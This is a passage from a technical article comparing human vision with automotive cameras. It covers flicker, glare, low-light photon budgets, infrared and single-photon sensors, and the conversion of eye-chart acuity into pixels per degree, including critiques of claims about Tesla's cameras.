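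Suppose a traffic light pulses 90 times a second and is lit for a tenth of each cycle, or 1.1 milliseconds out of 11.1. A 1-millisecond exposure that starts at a random moment will miss the pulse completely about four times in five. Taking more frames does not necessarily help. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes one frame for every three pulses, so if one frame misses the pulse, the next ones may miss it too, and the lamp will look dark for many frames in a row.

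The remedy is to expose for at least one full cycle. In daylight, a long exposure would overflow an ordinary pixel, so newer sensors give each pixel an extra capacitor to hold the surplus charge. Gabriel Bowers, an engineer at Mobileye, said in an interview with AutoSens, an organiser of automotive sensing conferences, that longer exposures reduce flicker but increase motion blur.

Bowers gave the example of a car that passes a street sign at 120 km/h and moves 37 centimetres during an 11-millisecond exposure. The image of the sign smears across about 3 micrometres of the sensor when the sign is 50 metres away, and 7 micrometres when it is 30 metres away. The pixels that Liu and colleagues consider for driving are 1 to 3 micrometres wide, so the blur from the nearer sign covers several of them. The blur more than doubles while the sign's image grows by only two-thirds, so the sign can become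 harder to read as the car approaches.

One Mobileye camera captures two high-dynamic-range images within each frame, one with a longer exposure than the other. The company says this is intended to improve low-light images by up to about two times and reduce night-time blur by up to about five times, under optimal conditions. It doesn't say how it measured either figure.

Eyes also blur fast movement, but a driver, unlike a camera fixed to the car, can follow a sign with their gaze and so keep its image nearly still on the retina.

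### How long adjustment takes

The eye adjusts to brighter light much faster than to darkness. Vangorp and colleagues note that nerve cells in the retina can respond to a new light level in less than 50 milliseconds. The pupil starts to narrow after about a fifth of a second. A person who steps into sunshine usually sees reasonably well within a few seconds, and the receptors finish adjusting over the next few minutes.

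In darkness, the receptors rebuild pigment that bright light has broken down. Cones recover most of their sensitivity in about 10 minutes. After that, the rods become more sensitive than the cones and keep improving for another 20 to 30 minutes. Drivers' eyes rarely adapt fully, because their own headlamps and those of other cars keep interrupting the process.

Vision is not quite normal in the meantime. Kilpeläinen, Nurminen and Donner (2011) found in *Effects of Mean Luminance Changes on Human Contrast Perception* that a change in average brightness alters how strong a contrast looks, and that the effect is large and lasting enough to matter in everyday viewing.

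The eye can adapt to a much wider range of light levels than a camera can, but a camera adjusts faster within its own range because it can change its exposure from one frame to the next. If a camera running at 30 frames a second takes three frames to settle, a car at 80 km/h travels a little over 2 metres in that time. A driver who needs 3 seconds to recover from an oncoming high beam travels 67 metres at that speed.

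### A tunnel exit

When a driver nears the end of a tunnel at noon, the road inside has a luminance of about 5 cd/m², which is typical for a lit tunnel. Outside, asphalt in full sun is at 3,000 cd/m² and white paint is at 25,000 cd/m². The ratio between the paint and the tunnel road is 5,000:1, or 74 dB, which equals Kunkel and Reinhard's figure for the eye and exceeds Jiang and Fairchild's.

The driver will therefore lose some detail, most likely on dark objects beside the bright opening. A stationary car just inside the exit may appear only as a silhouette, but that is enough to brake for. Vangorp and colleagues found that the eye adapts mainly to about half a degree around the point of gaze, so glancing at the tunnel wall recovers some of the detail lost while looking at the opening, although the glare remains.

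74 dB is well within a split-pixel camera's range. At an exposure where the tunnel road produces 100 electrons in the large detector, the sunlit asphalt would produce 60,000 and overflow it. The small detector, 100 times less sensitive, collects 600 electrons from the asphalt, for an SNR of 24, and 5,000 from the white paint. When Liu and colleagues simulated a tunnel, the large detector captured the inside and overflowed near the exit, while the combined image kept detail in both. An older camera with a single exposure would have lost detail in one of them.

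Driving into a tunnel is harder for people than driving out, because they have to adjust to the dark. Tunnel engineers compensate by lighting the first stretch more brightly than the rest. The camera handles both directions the same way.

### A low sun

A low sun is a more difficult case because of glare. Lighting engineers estimate veiling glare in the eye with a simple formula:

veiling luminance = 10 × E / θ²

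E is the illuminance at the eye from the source, in lux, and θ is the angle in degrees between the source and the direction of gaze. Suppose the sun is 10 degrees above the road and delivers 40,000 lux. The veil is 10 × 40,000 / 100, or 4,000 cd/m². The road ahead, which the sun strikes at a shallow angle, has a luminance of about 400 cd/m², and a pedestrian's dark coat about 200. Without glare, the coat is half as bright as the road. The veil raises the luminances to 4,400 and 4,200, so the coat is less than 5 per cent darker than the road. Scatter increases with age, and for a driver of 70 the veil is about twice as strong.

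Lowering the visor blocks the sun's direct path to the eye and removes most of the veil, although sunlight striking a dirty windscreen still scatters. Moving the head a few centimetres to put the sun behind the mirror or the edge of the roof works the same way. Squinting helps if the upper lid shades the pupil from the sun; otherwise it dims the road and the veil equally and leaves the contrast unchanged. These methods work poorly once the sun is only a degree or two above the road, because anything that blocks the sun also blocks the driver's view of the traffic.

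A driver can block the sun by lowering a visor or moving their head, but a fixed camera has neither option. A shorter exposure, like a squint, dims the road along with the veiling glare. A hood can shade the lens only from a sun outside the camera's field of view. A second camera with a narrow view of the road would leave a sun at 10 degrees out of frame, so a hood could shade its lens.

If a camera's lens scattered as much light as the eye does, the coat would be harder to distinguish from the road. Suppose the road yields 1,000 electrons per pixel, the coat yields 500, and the veil of scattered light adds 10,000 to each. The difference between road and coat is 500 electrons with or without the veil. Without the veil, the combined fluctuation of the two readings is √1,500, or about 39 electrons, and the difference is 13 times the fluctuation. With the veil, the fluctuation is √21,500, or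 about 147 electrons, and the difference is only 3.4 times the fluctuation.

The same numbers illustrate an error in camera testing that Koren describes. Stray light can raise a camera's score while making a pedestrian harder to detect. A tester who measured only the road patch would find that its SNR had risen from 32 to 105, because the veil adds photons. Koren's method avoids this error by measuring the difference across an edge.

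### Headlamps at night

Night scenes combine strong glare with very little light elsewhere. According to Liu and colleagues, headlamps and street lights can be up to five log units (100 dB) brighter than the dark areas near them. To show why a single exposure cannot capture this range, they used matching series of phone photographs of a cyclist and simulated images of a motorcyclist. As the exposure lengthened from 5 to 40 milliseconds, both riders became easier to see, until glare from the headlamps behind them covered much of their outlines.

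To test sensor designs, they built a physical simulation of 2,000 country-road scenes. For each scene, they calculated the light from the sky, headlamps, street lights and other lamps separately, so they could mix the four to simulate any time of day. They then passed the light through models of the sensor and of a lens with dust and scratches. The lens model leaves out reflections between surfaces, so real glare may be worse.

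In the scene with the motorcyclist, the split-pixel sensor made the rider more visible and kept a deer visible in the dark beside the road. Over the whole collection, it barely changed the detection scores, which range from 0 to 1. The score for cars stayed at 0.39, and the score for people rose from 0.224 to 0.244, which Liu and colleagues did not consider a significant gain. Their second design, which replaces some of the green filters with clear ones, raised the score for cars from 0.32 to 0.35.

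Liu and colleagues argue that averages hide the benefit in the few scenes where it matters. This is plausible, since most of their scenes have no rider in front of a headlamp, but they support it with selected examples rather than a separate score for such scenes. They also suggest comparing lidar with split-pixel cameras in future evaluations, since automotive lidar was developed partly to cope with glare and high dynamic range. A lidar that outperforms an ordinary camera at night might have a smaller advantage over a split-pixel camera.

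### Tesla's claim about raw sensor data

Tesla says it has solved the glare problem in software. If its "direct photon-counting" means the neural network receives raw sensor values, a road that looks washed out in the processed picture may still be present in the raw data.

The physics supports part of the claim. If an image processor compresses 120 dB into the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary picture, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, each level is 5.5 per cent brighter than the one below. In the low-sun example the coat was less than 5 per cent darker than the road, so both could be given the same level, which would make the pedestrian invisible in the picture. The raw values still differ by 500 electrons. A pedestrian also covers many pixels, and a network that in effect averages 100 of them would raise the ratio of difference to fluctuation from 3.4 to 34. Bowers, whose company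 competes with Tesla, also lists compressing brightness as one of the steps that can destroy detail in an image that looks well exposed.

However, raw data cannot recover detail that the sensor failed to record. If glare saturates a pixel in every exposure, road and pedestrian produce the same maximum value. Software can estimate the extra 10,000 electrons from the veil and subtract them, but it cannot remove their random fluctuation, which is why the ratio in the example was 3.4 and not 13. Tesla's statement that its method *eliminates* the loss of performance under glare is therefore too strong as a general claim.

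NHTSA recorded Tesla's statement about the method but did not present measurements to confirm it, and in March 2026 the agency was still examining collisions in reduced visibility. A picture of a washed-out road beside a clear version recovered from raw data would show that the information had survived in that scene. To show that the car uses this information, and how much it helps on the road, Tesla would have to test the old and new processing while driving towards a low sun and report how far away each version detected a pedestrian.

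## Low light: photons, noise and what headlamps reveal

After half an hour in complete darkness, a person can see a flash of about a hundred photons. But a driver at night has to pick out objects such as a dark coat against a background that is nearly as dark. This depends on contrast sensitivity, the inverse of the faintest light-dark difference that a viewer can detect at a given size and light level.

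### The faintest flash

In 1942, Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne measured the absolute threshold, the faintest flash a person can detect. After adapting to the dark, their observers reported whether they saw small, brief blue-green flashes about 20 degrees to one side of where they were looking, so that the light fell on a part of the retina rich in rods. An observer's threshold was the flash energy seen 60 per cent of the time, which ranged from 54 to 148 photons at the cornea, according to Reichardt in *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly*. The eye reflects or absorbs many of these photons before they reach the rods, and others pass through the retina, so the rods absorbed at most 5 to 14. These were spread over about 500 rods, so two would rarely land in the same one. Hecht and colleagues therefore concluded that a rod can respond to a single photon.

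Recordings from single toad rods confirmed this in the 1970s, as Pugh (2018) recounts in *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*. Pugh also lists later experiments in which people's average thresholds were between 43 and 110 photons. Observers could detect flashes a third as strong if they accepted more false reports.

Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, tested whether a person, and not just a rod, can detect one photon. Their light source produced photons in pairs. A sensitive camera caught one of each pair, so the researchers knew the other was on its way to the observer's eye. Three young men heard two beeps and had to say which one came with the photon. In 2,420 trials with exactly one photon, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. When they felt most confident, they were right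 60 per cent of the time. The overall result narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, but met it once the researchers added trials with an ordinary dim light.

Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, dispute that finding. They recorded from ganglion cells in primate retinas and found that the pathway that signals increases in light does not respond to most isolated photons. It responds when at least two arrive close together among roughly 2,000 rods, which filters out much of the retina's random noise. Five human observers came close to the physical limit at telling which of two dim flashes was brighter, but fell well short of it at detecting a flash in darkness. The researchers also report that observers did no better than chance in a repeat of the single-photon test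 with more trials. Even in near-total darkness, the retina therefore seems better suited to telling two light levels apart, which a driver needs to do, than to catching single photons.

### Quantum efficiency and the smallest visible contrast

In 1948 the physicist Albert Rose compared the eye, photographic film and television camera tubes by their quantum efficiency, the share of photons they use. He put the eye at 0.5 to 5 per cent. *Visual Aspects of Image Intensification* (van Meeteren, 1973) gives the range of published values for the dark-adapted eye as 0.5 to 10 per cent.

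Rose and Weimer (1989), in *Physical Limits to the Performance of Imaging Systems*, put the eye's efficiency at about 10 per cent and explained how to measure it. An experimenter makes electronic pictures of a subject, each from a known number of photons, and asks a viewer which one matches the same subject seen directly in dim light. If the eye needs ten times as many photons as the matching picture contains, its efficiency is 10 per cent. This figure includes every loss between the cornea and the viewer's answer.

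Rose and Weimer also estimated how far an object has to stand out from photon noise. They took a random pattern of dots, each representing a photon, and removed the dots inside small discs. A disc became clearly visible once it was missing about 25 dots. The random fluctuation in 25 photons is 5, so the signal-to-noise ratio has to be about 5. If a detector counts N photons from an object, the smallest contrast it can make out against a large, even background is therefore roughly

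smallest contrast = 5 / √N

The object has to differ from the background by at least 50 per cent with 100 photons, but by only 5 per cent with 10,000.

Lowering a detector's threshold would let it find fainter objects but would also produce more false detections. Suppose software checks 10,000 patches of each image for a pedestrian, 30 times a second. At a threshold of 3, random noise would trigger about 400 false detections a second. At a threshold of 5, it would trigger one every 12 seconds, and the software could eliminate most of those by requiring an object to appear in several consecutive frames. A fair comparison between a driver and a camera at night must therefore report false alarms as well as detections.

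### A photon budget for a pedestrian

The number of photons that an eye or a camera counts from an object is

photons counted = luminance × aperture area × solid angle × time × efficiency × 4.1 × 10¹⁵

The solid angle, in steradians, is the object's area divided by the square of its distance. The last number converts light units into photons. It follows from the standard value of 683 lumens per watt in RP Photonics' *luminosity functions*, and it applies to green light at 555 nanometres, where the eye is most sensitive in daylight. White light carries more photons per lumen, so the formula's counts are somewhat low, especially for a camera.

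For example, a pedestrian 60 metres away might wear a dark coat with a luminance of 0.1 cd/m². The visible part of the coat is 0.5 metres wide and 0.6 metres high, so it covers a solid angle of 0.000083 steradians. The driver's pupil is 6 millimetres across, and the eye collects light for about 0.1 seconds. The camera's lens opening is 4 millimetres across, and its exposure lasts 1/60 of a second.

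The camera's efficiency is the least certain number. Koren's *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation* leaves calculating a sensor's approximate efficiency to future work. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022) reports 70 per cent for one silicon design at a near-infrared wavelength of 850 nanometres. The table uses that value as a stand-in for the efficiency in visible light.

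| | Eye, at 10% efficiency | Eye, at 0.5% efficiency | Camera, at 70% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperture area | 28 mm² | 28 mm² | 13 mm² |
| Collection time | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.017 s |
| Photons arriving | 97,000 | 97,000 | 7,200 |
| Photons counted | 9,700 | 480 | 5,000 |
| Smallest contrast | 5% | 23% | 7% |

The eye receives over 13 times as many photons as the camera, because its opening has 2.25 times the area and it collects light for six times as long. But the camera detects a larger share of the photons it receives. If the eye detects 10 per cent of its photons, it detects more than the camera. At 5 per cent the two are level, and at 0.5 per cent the camera detects ten times as many. The published range for the eye's efficiency is too wide to show which detects more.

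A colour filter that blocks half the light raises the smallest contrast the camera can detect from 7 to 10 per cent. A lens opening of 8 millimetres would collect four times as much light and halve the limit. Drivers can't enlarge their pupils like this, and an older driver whose pupil opens to only 4.5 millimetres gets little more than half the light assumed in the table.

Readout noise also limits detection, and its total grows with the number of pixels. At 30 pixels per degree, the coat covers about 250 pixels, and each collects 20 electrons. With a readout error of 2 electrons per pixel, the smallest detectable contrast rises to 7.7 per cent. At 60 pixels per degree, the same light is spread over four times as many pixels, each adding its own error, and the smallest detectable contrast rises to 9.4 per cent.

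An image with 20 electrons per pixel would look very grainy. In *Psychophysical thresholds and digital camera sensitivity*, Xiao, Farrell and Wandell showed three observers discs with added random noise. The observers noticed the noise once it exceeded 3 to 5 per cent of the average brightness. A pixel has to capture about 1,000 photons to keep photon noise to about 3 per cent. A picture needs that many to look good, but a neural network can detect the coat by combining hundreds of noisier pixels.

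The eye combines light across an area too, but less completely than the formula assumes. Van Meeteren points out that the idea that the eye adds up light over an entire object, whatever its size, conflicts with experiments in which it summed light only over areas of fixed size. The eye also has noise of its own. Silvestre, Arleo and Allard (2018), in *Internal noise sources limiting contrast sensitivity*, measured how well four people could see striped patterns at different light levels. Photon noise limited them over a wide range of dim light when the stripes were fine, but spontaneous nerve activity was the main limit when the stripes were coarse. A coat at 60 metres is half a degree wide, which is closer to the coarse stripes, so a driver will probably do worse than the 5 per cent in the table.

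The budget also shows that the absolute threshold matters little on the road. The coat sends about a thousand times as many photons into the pupil as a flash at threshold. Its image would cover about 3,200 rods where they are densest. At the rate Pugh gives for primate rods, heat would trigger about two false signals in those rods in 0.1 seconds, while photons would trigger at least 480 signals.

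### Why a moving camera cannot simply expose for longer

A camera that exposed for 0.1 seconds, like the eye, would collect six times as many photons as in the table, but the image would blur. When a car turns a corner at 15 degrees a second, the view moves across the sensor by a quarter of a degree in 1/60 of a second and by 1.5 degrees in 0.1 seconds. The longer blur is three times the width of the coat, so most of the coat's contrast would be lost.

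Blur is less of a problem on a straight road. At 30 pixels per degree, a pedestrian crossing 60 metres ahead at 1.5 metres per second moves less than one pixel in 1/60 of a second and about four pixels in 0.1 seconds. Closer objects move across the image faster. At 80 km/h, a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the side shifts about 14 pixels in 0.1 seconds. A fixed camera cannot follow such a pedestrian as the eye can.

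Software can get around much of this by shifting several short exposures so that the object lines up, then adding them together. Six exposures of 1/60 of a second would lower the smallest detectable contrast from 7.7 per cent to about 3 per cent, even with six sets of readout errors. A neural network that processes video might learn to do something similar. But it has to estimate how the object moved, which is hardest when the object is barely visible in any single frame.

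### How vision declines in mesopic light

Mesopic vision is vision at dusk and under headlamps, when both rods and cones are at work. It covers luminances from a few cd/m² down to about 0.01 cd/m². *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels* (Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) reports how contrast sensitivity changes across this range and in brighter light. About 20 people viewed a faint striped patch on a screen and said which of four positions it was in. The stripes differed in brightness, or in colour along a red-green or a yellow-violet scale. The table gives the highest sensitivity at each light level, from curves that Wuerger and colleagues fitted to their results.

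| Background luminance (cd/m²) | Light-dark | Red-green | Yellow-violet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 51 | 509 | 64 |
| 2 | 37 | 143 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 54 | 5.5 |
| 0.02 | 7.8 | 16 | 3.8 |

The columns use a measure of contrast that makes red-green sensitivity look high, so only the change within each column is meaningful. In the light-dark column, a sensitivity of 51 means people could just see stripes when the light ones were about 4 per cent brighter than the dark ones. The light stripes had to be 12 per cent brighter at 0.2 cd/m² and 29 per cent brighter at 0.02 cd/m².

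Colour vision declines much faster than light-dark vision as light dims. From 200 to 0.02 cd/m², light-dark sensitivity fell by a factor of 6.5, yellow-violet sensitivity by 17 and red-green sensitivity by 32. A driver can therefore still see the shape of a coat when its colour no longer helps distinguish it from a hedge. Traffic lights and brake lights keep their colour because they emit their own bright light.

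Fine detail is also harder to see in dim light. Van Meeteren explains that the visual system adds up signals over larger areas of the retina, which makes faint contrasts easier to see but blurs small details. Extending the curves from Wuerger and colleagues to the strongest possible contrast gives a rough estimate of visual acuity, which they did not measure. At 200 cd/m², the finest visible stripes are about one arcminute wide (20/20 vision). At 0.2 cd/m² they are nearly four times as wide (about 20/75), and at 0.02 cd/m² about seven times as wide (20/140).

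Most drivers would probably do worse than these participants, who were mostly young, had adapted fully to the light level, knew a pattern was present and could look for as long as they liked.

### What headlamps reveal

Li and colleagues put the reach of low beams at around 60 metres, compared with Schoettle's 75, and that of high beams at over 150 metres. But the distance at which headlamps reveal a pedestrian varies widely with what the pedestrian is wearing.

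The luminance of a matt coat at distance d, lit by a beam of intensity I, is

luminance = reflectance × I / (π × d²)

Suppose that a pair of high beams sends 60,000 candelas towards a pedestrian's coat. A pair of low beams, which point downwards, sends only 4,000 candelas that high. The coat falls to 0.1 cd/m², the value in the photon budget, at these distances:

| Clothing | Low beams | High beams |
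|---|---|---|
| Dark coat, reflects 5% | 25 m | 98 m |
| White coat, reflects 80% | 100 m | 390 m |

Under these assumptions, changing from a dark coat to a white one extends the distance about as much as switching from low to high beams. Retroreflective strips extend it further than white cloth does because they send most of the light back towards the car instead of scattering it in all directions.

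The dark coat remains visible beyond 25 metres, but contrast sensitivity falls by almost half between 25 and 56 metres. At 56 metres, the coat's luminance on low beams is 0.02 cd/m², the lowest level that Wuerger and colleagues tested. With the reaction time and dry-road friction that Schoettle used, a driver who notices the coat at 56 metres can stop from about 70 km/h, compared with just under 40 km/h for a driver who notices it at 25 metres.

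A pedestrian's visibility depends as much on the background as on the coat. Against darkness, even a dim coat stands out as a lighter shape, but on a street-lit road it may appear as a dark silhouette. As the car approaches, its headlamps brighten the coat, and at some point the coat can match the road behind it, making the pedestrian temporarily harder for both a driver and a camera to detect. With high beams and a road luminance of 1 cd/m², this would happen at about 30 metres, ignoring light from the street lamps on the coat.

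The calculation gives the light available at each distance, but drivers also have to be looking in the right direction and recognise the shape as a person. A camera in the same car depends on the same headlamps and contrast. It records the whole scene continuously, but its software still has to recognise the pedestrian, so night-time tests of automatic braking are a better guide to the complete system than sensor measurements.

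### Near-infrared and thermal cameras

Near-infrared light, with wavelengths slightly longer than those of red light, can illuminate the road without dazzling other drivers. Ordinary silicon sensors respond to it up to about 1,100 nanometres, though most colour cameras have a filter that blocks it. A carmaker that removes the filter and adds infrared lamps can in effect keep an invisible high beam on all the time.

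Li and colleagues compare two common wavelengths for such lamps. At 850 nanometres the silicon design mentioned earlier has an efficiency of 70 per cent, but people can see the lamp as a deep red glow in the dark. At 940 nanometres the lamp is invisible and sunlight interferes less than half as much, but efficiency falls to 50 per cent. The image also differs from what a driver sees, with plants, for instance, appearing brighter. Some sensors record both colour and near infrared by giving certain pixels an infrared filter, but infrared light also leaks into the colour pixels, and software has to correct the distorted colours.

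Human eyes can't use near-infrared light, even though sunlight contains more photons in that range than at the wavelengths the eye detects best. Rose and Weimer explain that if the eye were tuned to the near infrared, its own warmth would flood it with false signals at night.

Longer-wavelength infrared light, between 1.4 and 3 micrometres, can in theory penetrate fog and smoke better than visible light, according to Li and colleagues, and the night sky emits some of it. The benefit in fog may be small, since many fog droplets are larger than these wavelengths and scatter visible and infrared light in much the same way. Silicon does not respond to this range, so the cameras need more expensive materials.

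Thermal cameras detect infrared radiation at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. People, animals and warm engines emit this radiation themselves, so the camera needs no lamp and the colour of a person's coat makes no difference. In the usual design, incoming radiation slightly warms each pixel and changes its electrical resistance, and the camera turns these changes into an image.

Thermal cameras rely on temperature differences. Planck's law describes how much radiation a warm body emits at each wavelength. At 10 micrometres, clothing at 25 °C emits about 29 per cent more radiation than a background at 10 °C, a strong contrast that a moonless night does not reduce. On a hot evening, with clothing at 27 °C and a background at 25 °C, the difference shrinks to about 3 per cent. Thermal cameras also cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, and they must be mounted outside the windscreen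 because glass blocks these wavelengths.

A car with both ordinary cameras and near-infrared or thermal ones, and no lidar or radar, would still be camera-only. But it would detect pedestrians using radiation that human drivers cannot see, so human driving would not be evidence that such a system was necessary or sufficient.

### Single-photon sensors

A single-photon avalanche diode, or SPAD, is a pixel in which one absorbed photon triggers a burst of current large enough to count directly, so readout adds almost no error. A SPAD camera can take thousands of extremely short exposures a second, and software can align and add them without accumulating the readout error that an ordinary sensor adds to each exposure.

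Ubicept, which develops software for these sensors, compared a one-megapixel SPAD camera with a five-megapixel dashboard camera on a night drive through a town. In one frame, trees in a fairly well-lit area were visible in the SPAD camera's picture but lost in noise in the dashboard camera's. In another, the dashboard camera showed a sharp window next to a badly blurred container, although both were moving at the same speed relative to the car. Ubicept attributes this to the dashboard camera's mix of short and long exposures.

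Ubicept acknowledges that the comparison was not entirely fair. The SPAD camera was outside the car, while the dashboard camera was behind the windscreen, which added glare. Ubicept also switched to a lens designed for high dynamic range after early tests showed that glare from standard lenses greatly reduced contrast. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the lens and the mounting position. Ubicept did not measure how far away either camera, or a driver, could detect a pedestrian.

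The photon budget indicates how much a better sensor could help. At 0.1 cd/m², a perfect detector that counted every photon would lower the smallest contrast the camera can detect in 1/60 of a second from 7.7 to 5.9 per cent. At 0.01 cd/m², where readout error is larger than photon noise, the threshold would fall from 38 to 19 per cent. Even then, a coat that differs from its background by 10 per cent would be invisible in a single exposure. To detect it, the camera would need a larger lens, a longer collection time or more light on the road.

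## Sharpness: visual acuity and pixels per degree

Even in good light, a camera can miss a pedestrian if too few pixels cover them. Opticians measure an eye's sharpness with letter charts, and engineers count a camera's pixels. Both are measuring angles, so one figure converts into the other.

### From an eye chart to pixels

Visual acuity is the finest detail a person can resolve. On a Snellen chart, the standard chart of shrinking letters, the letters on the 20/20 line are five arcminutes tall when read from 20 feet, and their strokes and gaps are one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) wide. Someone with 20/40 vision needs letters twice as large, so they have to stand 20 feet away to read what a person with 20/20 vision can read from 40.

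The conversion is easier to see with stripes than with letters. If each light or dark stripe is one arcminute wide, a pair takes up two arcminutes and 30 pairs, or cycles, fit into one degree. A camera needs at least one pixel per stripe, or 60 pixels per degree. For other levels of acuity,

pixels per degree = 1,200 / second number of the Snellen fraction

so 20/40 corresponds to 30 pixels per degree and 20/60 to 20. Television engineers use the same figure. According to *Impact of Display Sub-Pixel Arrays on Perceived Gloss and Transparency*, the recommended viewing distance for a screen is the one that gives 30 cycles per degree.

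Sixty pixels per degree is a bare minimum. If every stripe falls half on one pixel and half on the next, each pixel receives an equal mix of light and dark, and the pattern turns an even grey. A camera needs more than 60 pixels per degree to resolve the stripes wherever they fall.

Many people also see better than 20/20. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) moved a monitor on a motorised rail towards and away from 18 observers to vary the pixels per degree smoothly. In each trial, the observers watched the screen during two intervals and said in which one fine black and white stripes appeared. On average they could do this at up to 94 pixels per degree, or about 20/13, and some individuals reached 120, or 20/10. The limit was similar when observers picked the sharper of two images of text.

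These were favourable conditions. Most observers were students or laboratory members, their average age was 25, and the stripes had nearly the maximum possible contrast. Detecting stripes is also easier than identifying a shape. Still, a camera with 60 pixels per degree matches a clinical standard but resolves much less detail than a sharp-sighted young adult looking straight at something.

### One sensor behind different lenses

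A lens with a wider view spreads the same pixels over more of the scene. For example, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall standing 150 metres away spans 0.65 degrees vertically. For a sensor 2,880 pixels wide, a common width for a five-megapixel automotive chip, the results are as follows if the lens spreads the pixels evenly.

| Width of view | Pixels per degree | Equivalent acuity | Height of pedestrian |
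|---|---|---|---|
| 35° | 82 | 20/15 | 53 pixels |
| 60° | 48 | 20/25 | 31 pixels |
| 80° | 36 | 20/33 | 23 pixels |
| 120° | 24 | 20/50 | 16 pixels |
| 144° | 20 | 20/60 | 13 pixels |
| 168° | 17 | 20/70 | 11 pixels |

With the 35-degree lens, the sensor is sharper than 20/20 vision, and each of the pedestrian's legs is four or five pixels wide. With the 120-degree lens, each leg is little more than one pixel wide. The 35-degree camera would still have 16 pixels on the pedestrian at 514 metres.

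Engineers who build research cars face the same choice. In *X-CAR*, Mehr, Ghorai and colleagues (2022) started with cameras that spread 1,920 pixels over 200 degrees, which is fewer than 10 pixels per degree, or about 20/125. They had problems with colour, dynamic range and darkened edges, among others, so they switched to seven cameras with sensors 2,880 pixels wide. Five have 80-degree lenses and cover the surroundings, and two have 60-degree lenses and face forwards.

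Not all real lenses spread pixels evenly across the view. A lens that keeps straight lines straight stretches the edges of the picture, leaving fewer pixels per degree in the middle. With a 120-degree view, such a lens would leave only 14.5 pixels per degree at the centre, equivalent to about 20/83 vision, and the pedestrian would be 9 pixels tall. Lens designers can avoid this by letting straight lines curve in the image.

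A sensor would have to be 7,200 pixels wide to provide 60 pixels per degree across 120 degrees. If Waymo's 17-megapixel sensor has a 3:2 aspect ratio, it is about 5,000 pixels wide and could provide that resolution, equivalent to 20/20 vision, across about 84 degrees.

### Krafcik's estimate for Tesla's cameras

John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, made this kind of comparison in January 2026. Electrek's *Waymo founder John Krafcik* quotes him describing a car with seven five-megapixel cameras, only one of which has a narrow view. The others spread their pixels so widely, he said, that their effective vision is "more like 20/60 or 20/70", and they "wouldn't even pass a DMV vision test" (the DMV is California's Department of Motor Vehicles).

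Krafcik's figures amount to 20 or 17 pixels per degree. A 2,880-pixel sensor has that resolution if its lens spreads the pixels evenly over 144 to 168 degrees. With a lens that keeps straight lines straight, it has that resolution at the centre of a view about 103 to 111 degrees wide. The estimate is therefore reasonable for a very wide-angle camera but too low for one with a view of 80 or 90 degrees. Krafcik gave no lens angles in the remarks that Electrek quoted. The sensor meets California's screening standard of 20/40, or 30 pixels per degree, if an evenly spread view is no wider than 96 degrees.

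He also said the car had "a really bad case of myopia". That description poorly fits the narrow camera he had just exempted, which would easily pass the test with a 35-degree lens. People also see less sharply to the sides, and a licence test measures how well they see what they look at directly. The relevant test for a car is whether its narrow camera points where the car needs fine detail.

Krafcik has at least a reputational stake in the argument. He ran Tesla's main robotaxi rival and made the comparison while arguing that cars need lidar and radar.

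### An eye chart at night

The Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's driving software, tested Tesla's cameras with an eye chart. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, described the test in Benzinga's *Tesla’s HW3-Equipped Cars ‘Legally Blind’ In California By DMV Definition*. The testers used 2023 Model 3 cars with one-megapixel cameras, an older generation than the cameras Krafcik described. At night, they could read the 20/60 letters in the camera's picture but not the 20/40 or 20/20 letters.

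The result is plausible, since one-megapixel sensors are typically about 1,280 pixels wide, which gives 20 pixels per degree over a 64-degree field of view. Darkness may have made the result worse, and a camera with a narrower field of view would have done better. The result cannot be applied to Tesla's five-megapixel cameras, which have more than twice as many pixels across.

O'Dowd wrongly called the cars "legally blind" by the DMV's definition. In the United States, legal blindness begins at 20/200. The 20/40 line is a screening standard, and California licenses some drivers who do not meet it.

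He also reported that the system made four errors in a driving test, enough to fail, and did not correctly interpret a "road closed" sign. More pixels won't help if a car can't interpret a sign even when its letters are large in the picture.

O'Dowd has interests of his own. Besides campaigning against Tesla, he founded Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems to carmakers.

### What a pixel count leaves out

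Pixels per degree set an upper limit on the detail in a single picture, but lens blur and colour filters keep a camera below it. If the lens blurs each point of light to a width of two pixels, a camera with 60 pixels per degree resolves little more than one with 30 and a perfect lens. In the usual colour mosaic, only one pixel in four has a red filter, so a distant red lamp registers mainly on pixels spaced twice as far apart as those in the full grid.

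Noise limits detail in dim light. In the earlier example of a dark coat at 60 metres, each pixel collected 20 electrons. Under Rose and Weimer's rule, that is too few for a single pixel to show even a completely black spot reliably.

Compression can also remove detail. Most video formats store colour at half the resolution of brightness, on the assumption that viewers won't notice. Ashraf and colleagues found that this assumption holds for yellow and violet patterns, which their observers could see only up to 53 pixels per degree, but not for red and green ones, which they could see up to 89. A car's neural network may receive uncompressed images, in which case an eye-chart test based on saved video would understate the detail available to the network.

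Movement can cancel the benefit of a narrow lens. In the earlier example of a car turning a corner, the view shifts by a quarter of a degree during one exposure, which horizontally blurs detail finer than about 20/300 with any lens. With a 1-millisecond exposure in daylight, the shift is less than one arcminute, and the narrow lens keeps nearly all its advantage.

A video camera can also resolve finer detail by combining frames. As the car moves, the pixels land on slightly different parts of the scene in each frame. Four frames offset by half a pixel, across and down, sample the scene on a grid twice as fine, so a camera with 24 pixels per degree could in principle approach 48. To achieve this, the lens must be sharp enough and the software must align the frames to within a fraction of a pixel. A moving pedestrian is much harder to align than a parked car because the pedestrian's limbs change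 position between frames.

### Locating an edge between two pixels

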